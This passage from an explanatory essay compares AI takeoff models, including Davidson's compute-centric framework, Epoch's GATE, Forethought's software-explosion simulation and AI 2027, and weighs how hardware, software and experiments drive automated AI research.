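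It is harder to say what much smarter researchers would do, because Whitfill and Wu's data only show how laboratories traded computing power against the human staff they could hire. An AI that understood why training methods work might need far fewer tests, or it might think of ideas that could only be tested at great expense. The *TasteVal* results support the first possibility on small problems, but they don't establish it for frontier training, where one experiment may cost more than the entire benchmark.

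### Fewer, faster workers

The number of copies and their speed cancelled out in the earlier formula for AI labour, but they don't cancel out in research, because parallel workers duplicate effort and start projects before they can learn from their colleagues' results. Leaving experiments aside, a simple way to include this penalty is

pace of research = speed × copies^λ

Suppose a laboratory can run either 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times human speed. Both options provide the same total AI labour. The team of faster copies makes progress 3.2 times as quickly as the larger team if λ is 0.5, and twice as quickly if λ is 0.7. The two teams progress at the same rate only if λ is 1.

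Since very fast copies get less total work out of each chip, the laboratory might be able to run fewer than 100. With λ at 0.5, ten copies at ten times human speed would match the research progress of the original 1,000. With λ at 0.7, the laboratory would need 37. Measured in human-programmer equivalents, AI labour would fall by 90% or 63% respectively, while research continued at the same pace. By that measure, AI labour might even fall back below that of the human programmers without contributing any less to progress.

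With fewer workers, each one can also run more experiments. If a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a month, 1,000 workers get one each and have to choose it without seeing the others' results. With 100 workers, each gets ten and can base the next experiment on the last.

However, fast workers still have to wait for experiments to finish. If one round of research takes six hours of thinking and coding followed by an 18-hour experiment, making the workers ten times faster shortens the round from 24 hours to 18.6. If the workers stay at their old speed but chips run the experiment twice as fast, the round takes 15 hours. With both changes, it takes 9.6 hours. Faster chips can therefore speed up research by shortening experiments, even when they do little to speed up the AI workers.

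More chips can't always replace faster ones. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that their efficiency figures apply to experiments run one after another. Twenty experiments of two hours each take 40 hours in sequence, and the researcher can use earlier results to plan later experiments. Twenty chips could finish them all in two hours, but the researcher would have to choose every experiment in advance. Extra chips can shorten a single large training run by sharing the work, though only up to a point.

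Fast workers can use some of the waiting time to think. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn stopped Claude Opus 5.0 from going idle between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. At 80 tokens a second, 200,000 tokens take 42 minutes. A copy ten times as fast would need about four minutes. That difference matters little during an 18-hour experiment but a great deal during a ten-minute one.

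## How takeoff models weigh hardware and software

Faster chips, larger budgets, better software and scarce experiments affect a laboratory at the same time, and each can speed up or slow down the others. Takeoff models combine them in one set of equations. Their results are hard to compare because the models cover different periods. One measures the time from when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work to when it can do all of it. Another starts when AI has already replaced every researcher at a laboratory, so it can't show whether hardware or software made AI labour overtake human labour.

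### A gap and a speed

Several later models build on one that Tom Davidson published in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to being able to automate 100%. He assumed that AI's abilities depend on the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

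Davidson's best guess was that automating all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two such leaps might span the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

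Davidson expected investment to rise quickly once companies and governments recognised AI's economic potential. After that, even without AI's help, he expected software to grow at a continuous rate of 31% a year, hardware price-performance at about 23% initially and worldwide spending on chips at about 22%. On those figures, software supplies 41% of the combined growth and hardware (price-performance and spending together) supplies 59%. Developers could also add to growth by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, until that share reached a limit.

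More recent growth figures are much higher for both computation and efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse give yearly rates for training of 4.5-fold for computation and 3-fold for efficiency. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would close in 3.5 years without any help from AI. Software's share of the growth hardly changes, at 42%.

In the full model, AI also speeds up hardware research, software research and the economy that pays for both. If AI can do half the tasks in a field, output at least doubles because people can concentrate on the other half, but it rises at most 8-fold, however many copies of the AI run. If AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, output rises between 4-fold and 64-fold. The upper limits follow the same formula as the ceiling in Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 instead of 0.61.

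| Version of Davidson's model | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, without AI's help | 8 |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 |
| Full model, best guesses | 5 |
| Full model, median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 |

Including AI's own work cuts the best guess from 12 years to 5. The 12-year estimate leaves AI out of hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy at once, so comparing the two figures doesn't separate their effects. But the simulations show hardware and software accelerating together.

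| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of price-performance (years) | Doubling time of software (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These are medians that Davidson took separately for each quantity, so the two figures in a row may come from different runs.

In Davidson's model, AI labour overtakes human labour in quantity long before AI can do every task. His best guesses imply that when developers can train an AI that does all cognitive work, they will have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Only tens of thousands of people work on software for leading AI systems. He found that a shortage of computing power to run copies rarely held back automation. More hardware therefore brings full automation closer in the model mainly by letting developers train more capable systems, and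 serial speed is not one of the three factors.

### What a sensitivity ranking can show

Davidson also moved each parameter from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks mattered most for the length of takeoff, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for researchers working in parallel and the returns to software research. In a separate set of runs, cutting the median training requirement 100,000-fold shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

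Open Philanthropy's list of the seven most important parameters leaves out the returns to hardware research. Hardware could still contribute a lot, because a sensitivity ranking depends on how uncertain each input is as well as on how much it contributes. For example, if hardware is certain to double every year and software grows somewhere between 1.5-fold and 3-fold, a hundredfold gap closes in 4.2 years with slow software growth and 2.6 years with fast. Software would rank first because it is the only uncertain input. If hardware stopped growing, the same gap would take 11.4 years to close with slow software growth and 4.2 years with fast.

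Hardware is important in Davidson's fastest scenarios. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a rapid rise in spending on training runs a central role in takeoffs of less than a year. Developers can achieve this rise by using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips, without waiting for better ones, but they can't repeat it once they are using most of the chips.

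Davidson set the growth of investment by judgement, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* an imaginary planner chooses it within the model. The planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software, to maximise the long-run benefit from consumption. Spending on AI raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and supplies more labour for each. The extra output then funds further investment.

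This structure makes it hard to attribute growth to hardware or software alone. If software research became less productive, the planner could move money into chips, and hardware growth would replace part of the lost growth. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly, which slow this response. In the basic version, the planner knows the future and so can invest in AI before it is useful. Real investors can't do this reliably, and an optional extension includes their uncertainty.

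*GATE* lets users set the returns to research, the cost of rapid expansion, the limits of hardware efficiency and the effective compute needed for full automation. The date when AI labour overtakes human labour depends on those settings, so the model is better for comparing scenarios than for making a single forecast.

### Software growth on constant hardware

Davidson and Thomas Houlden held hardware constant in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each working at 30 times human speed. AI labour is then 900 times the human labour it replaces, so the simulation begins long after the quantity of AI labour has overtaken that of human labour.

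A 900-fold rise in labour speeds up research by much less than 900-fold, because the number of experiments stays fixed and parallel workers duplicate effort. In Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they give a 15-fold speed-up. If a laboratory instead ran 900 copies at human speed, AI labour would be the same but the speed-up would be only 7.7-fold.

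Other methods gave different answers. Five AI researchers' guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress averaged 5-fold, equivalent to 10-fold for software alone. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, the software figure rose to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

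The pace of software progress then depends on r, which has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in the model. With median values, the second doubling of software takes 97% as long as the first, so progress barely accelerates. The second doubling takes 89% as long if r is 2.4, and 115% if r is 0.6. In every run, r falls towards zero as software approaches its limits, which are estimated to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

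The simulations gave a 57% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, would happen within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden assumed software supplied only half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

The initial speed-up explains much of this result. If software progress immediately became at least 6 times faster and stayed at that pace, three years of progress would fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden's range implies a 60% chance of a speed-up that large. The table compares their other results in the same way.

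| Amount of AI progress | Chance in their simulations | Chance if the new pace stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows roughly cancel out. But feedback makes a large difference over four months, because it can compress several years of progress into a short period.

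Forethought also varies one input at a time. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole process twice as fast. Raising r makes progress accelerate more quickly and for longer, and more distant limits let software reach a higher level before it stops improving. Davidson and Houlden consider the distance to those limits a "massive" remaining uncertainty. To fit 30 years of progress into one year, software would have to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude, unless researchers found a fundamentally different way to build AI.

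Holding hardware constant matters less in this scenario than it would earlier. If computing power kept growing at its recent pace, it would directly add about half a year of AI progress each year, while software adds three or more years in most of the runs. But growing hardware would also allow more experiments, and AI could help to produce chips faster. The simulation also starts with enough computing power to run the automated laboratory and does not model the hardware growth that provided it.

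Better software would mostly provide more workers, with a smaller gain in speed. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold rise in effective compute might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million working at 120 times human speed. That would be 1,000 times as many researchers working 4 times as fast, and each would also be much more capable.

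The AI Futures Project used another method for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI development. According to Forethought, the scenario's forecast relies less on r and more on estimates of how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. For example, if people would need ten years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the work takes one year. This method avoids extrapolating r far beyond past experience, but its result depends directly on the time people would need and the speedup from AI, neither of which anyone has observed.

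The AI Futures Project estimated that AI matching the best human programmers would speed up AI progress about 5-fold, while AI matching the best researchers would speed it up 417-fold. The difference reflects the value the project placed on better research judgement. The project also interviewed AI researchers, who thought having only a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by 40%. In the formula with an elasticity of substitution of 1, this implies a weight of 0.22 on computing power, compared with 0.7 from the Google DeepMind researcher's earlier guess and the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden used. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

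### Hardware and software research that help each other

Models that cover only software can leave out growth that depends on several fields improving together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) treat research fields as a network in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, which can improve both software and the next chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

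The connections between hardware and software can determine whether growth accelerates, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1% more software efficiency speeds up the flow of new software improvements by 0.8% and the flow of new hardware improvements by 0.3%. Suppose also that 1% more hardware speeds up hardware improvements by 0.8% and software improvements by 0.3%. With hardware fixed, each 1% gain in software raises the flow of software improvements by only 0.8%, so percentage growth slows. But if software and hardware both rise by 1%, both flows rise by 1.1%, and percentage growth accelerates. Neither can sustain the acceleration alone, so it would make no sense to say that one of them decided the outcome.

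In a network with many fields, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects takes the place of the 1.1. This single number measures the combined strength of all the connections. Growth accelerates by itself when the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When software research was fully automated along with 5% of other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The scenario combines automation in software and other sectors, so the six-year figure doesn't separate their contributions. It also assumes full automation of software research, which is a much stronger condition than AI labour overtaking human labour.

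Revenue can create a similar connection inside one company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which a better model earns more money, the company spends that money on computing power for training, and the next model is better. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without better software. Other loops involve data and computing power for experiments and AI workers. The economists expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than software research, and they have not yet estimated the combined strength of all the loops.

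### Whether the software loop is strong enough yet

They did make a rough estimate for the software loop with training compute held fixed. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from different benchmarks into one score. The calculation multiplies three effects:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from software

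The loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration if the product of three terms exceeds 1: the return to research (r), the proportional gain in research productivity per ECI point, and the ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural log of software efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year in the data, so r is about 1. Past models suggest that the third term is 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Each ECI point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points double research productivity, which is enough to offset the rising difficulty of the next doubling of software efficiency.

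*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The economists assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true strength would be even lower.

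The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on the growth rate of software. The same paper lists another estimate, from Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using this instead of the 3-fold figure, with everything else unchanged, doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which AI would already exceed. With 3-fold growth, AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to meet the condition, but with 10-fold growth a 3.2-fold gain would be enough.

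The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI probably became more useful with each release. If most of the gain came late in that period, the current figure could be well above 9%. The economists say the effect is probably growing.

A strong software loop could still stop early if AI improves only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. They may be most common in work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, because AI can try many changes and keep those that succeed.

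### Separating the causes of past progress

All of these models use past growth to set their inputs, which is a problem because labour, hardware and software have been growing together. Greenblatt, for example, estimates that algorithms have recently improved about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while research labour, on an adjusted measure, has grown about 1.6-fold and hardware about 4-fold.

Many combinations of causes fit those three figures. The table shows three ways to divide an assumed 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms among those causes. A return of 2 on an input, for example, means that doubling the input over time doubles algorithmic efficiency twice.

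| Explanation of past progress | Return to labour | Return to hardware | What happens if AI does all the research on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour caused all of it | 2.7 | 0 | Progress accelerates |
| Labour and hardware have equal returns | 0.67 | 0.67 | Progress slows down |
| Hardware caused all of it | 0 | 0.9 | Progress stops |

In the middle explanation, hardware accounts for three-quarters of past progress because it grew much faster than labour. All three explanations reproduce past growth exactly, so a longer record of the same steady rates couldn't help distinguish them.

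Even perfect data on inputs would leave a further problem, because the value of better software may depend on the amount of hardware. Most models write AI's capability as C = A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. In that equation, improving software tenfold always raises capability tenfold. To show how different the truth could be, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme alternative:

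C = min(A, T) × T

Here software improvements help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so C is 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves C unchanged, while raising only T to 1,000 increases C tenfold. Raising both increases it a hundredfold. An analyst who saw only the hundredfold rise and used the standard equation would credit hardware and software with a factor of ten each. The analyst would then wrongly predict that software could keep raising capability after hardware growth stopped.

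Algorithms have improved faster at large scales, but this may reflect where laboratories looked for improvements. Their computing power has been growing rapidly, so they have had every reason to look for methods that work well at large scales, and they may have neglected methods that would help on fixed hardware. If so, AI researchers on fixed hardware could turn to those methods, and the past record would understate what they could achieve.

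### Where the models disagree

| Model | What drives growth | What stays fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | Software, price-performance and spending, all with AI's help | The mapping from effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do | Median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
| *GATE* | Investment in chips and in hardware and software research | The set of tasks in the economy | Depends on the user's scenario |
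| *AI 2027* forecast | AI speeding up work that people would otherwise do | Estimates of how long people would need | 5-fold speed-up from the best AI programmers, 417-fold from the best AI researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | Software research by AI | Computing power | 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year |
| Davidson and colleagues | Connected research fields and rising output | Levels of automation in the main scenario | Singularity within six years |
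| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, rough estimate | Software research by people and AI | Training compute | Software loop is probably below the threshold |

Some disagreements are about inputs, and better measurements could resolve them. Davidson's 2023 model started from a cautious software doubling time of 2.5 years, while his 2025 model with Houlden used three months. Part of this tenfold difference comes from a broader definition of software, which counts gains in ability as if they were extra copies, and part from a different view of how fast software improves. Researchers also disagree about the productivity gain from each new model and the weight on computing power for experiments, for which their guesses range from 0.22 to 0.7.

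Takeoff models can also give opposite answers from the same numbers because they are structured differently. If computing power is fixed, the software loop's estimated strength of 0.56 falls short of the 1 needed to sustain acceleration. If revenue can also buy more computing power, acceleration can be sustained as long as the economic loops supply the remaining 0.44.

The models also differ in whether people still do part of the work. Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* include the period in which AI gradually takes over tasks, so users can find when AI labour overtakes human labour and see what hardware contributes before then. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation begins with full automation and 900 times the human labour. It finds that software could drive several years of progress in one year, which could hold even if reaching that starting point depended heavily on hardware.
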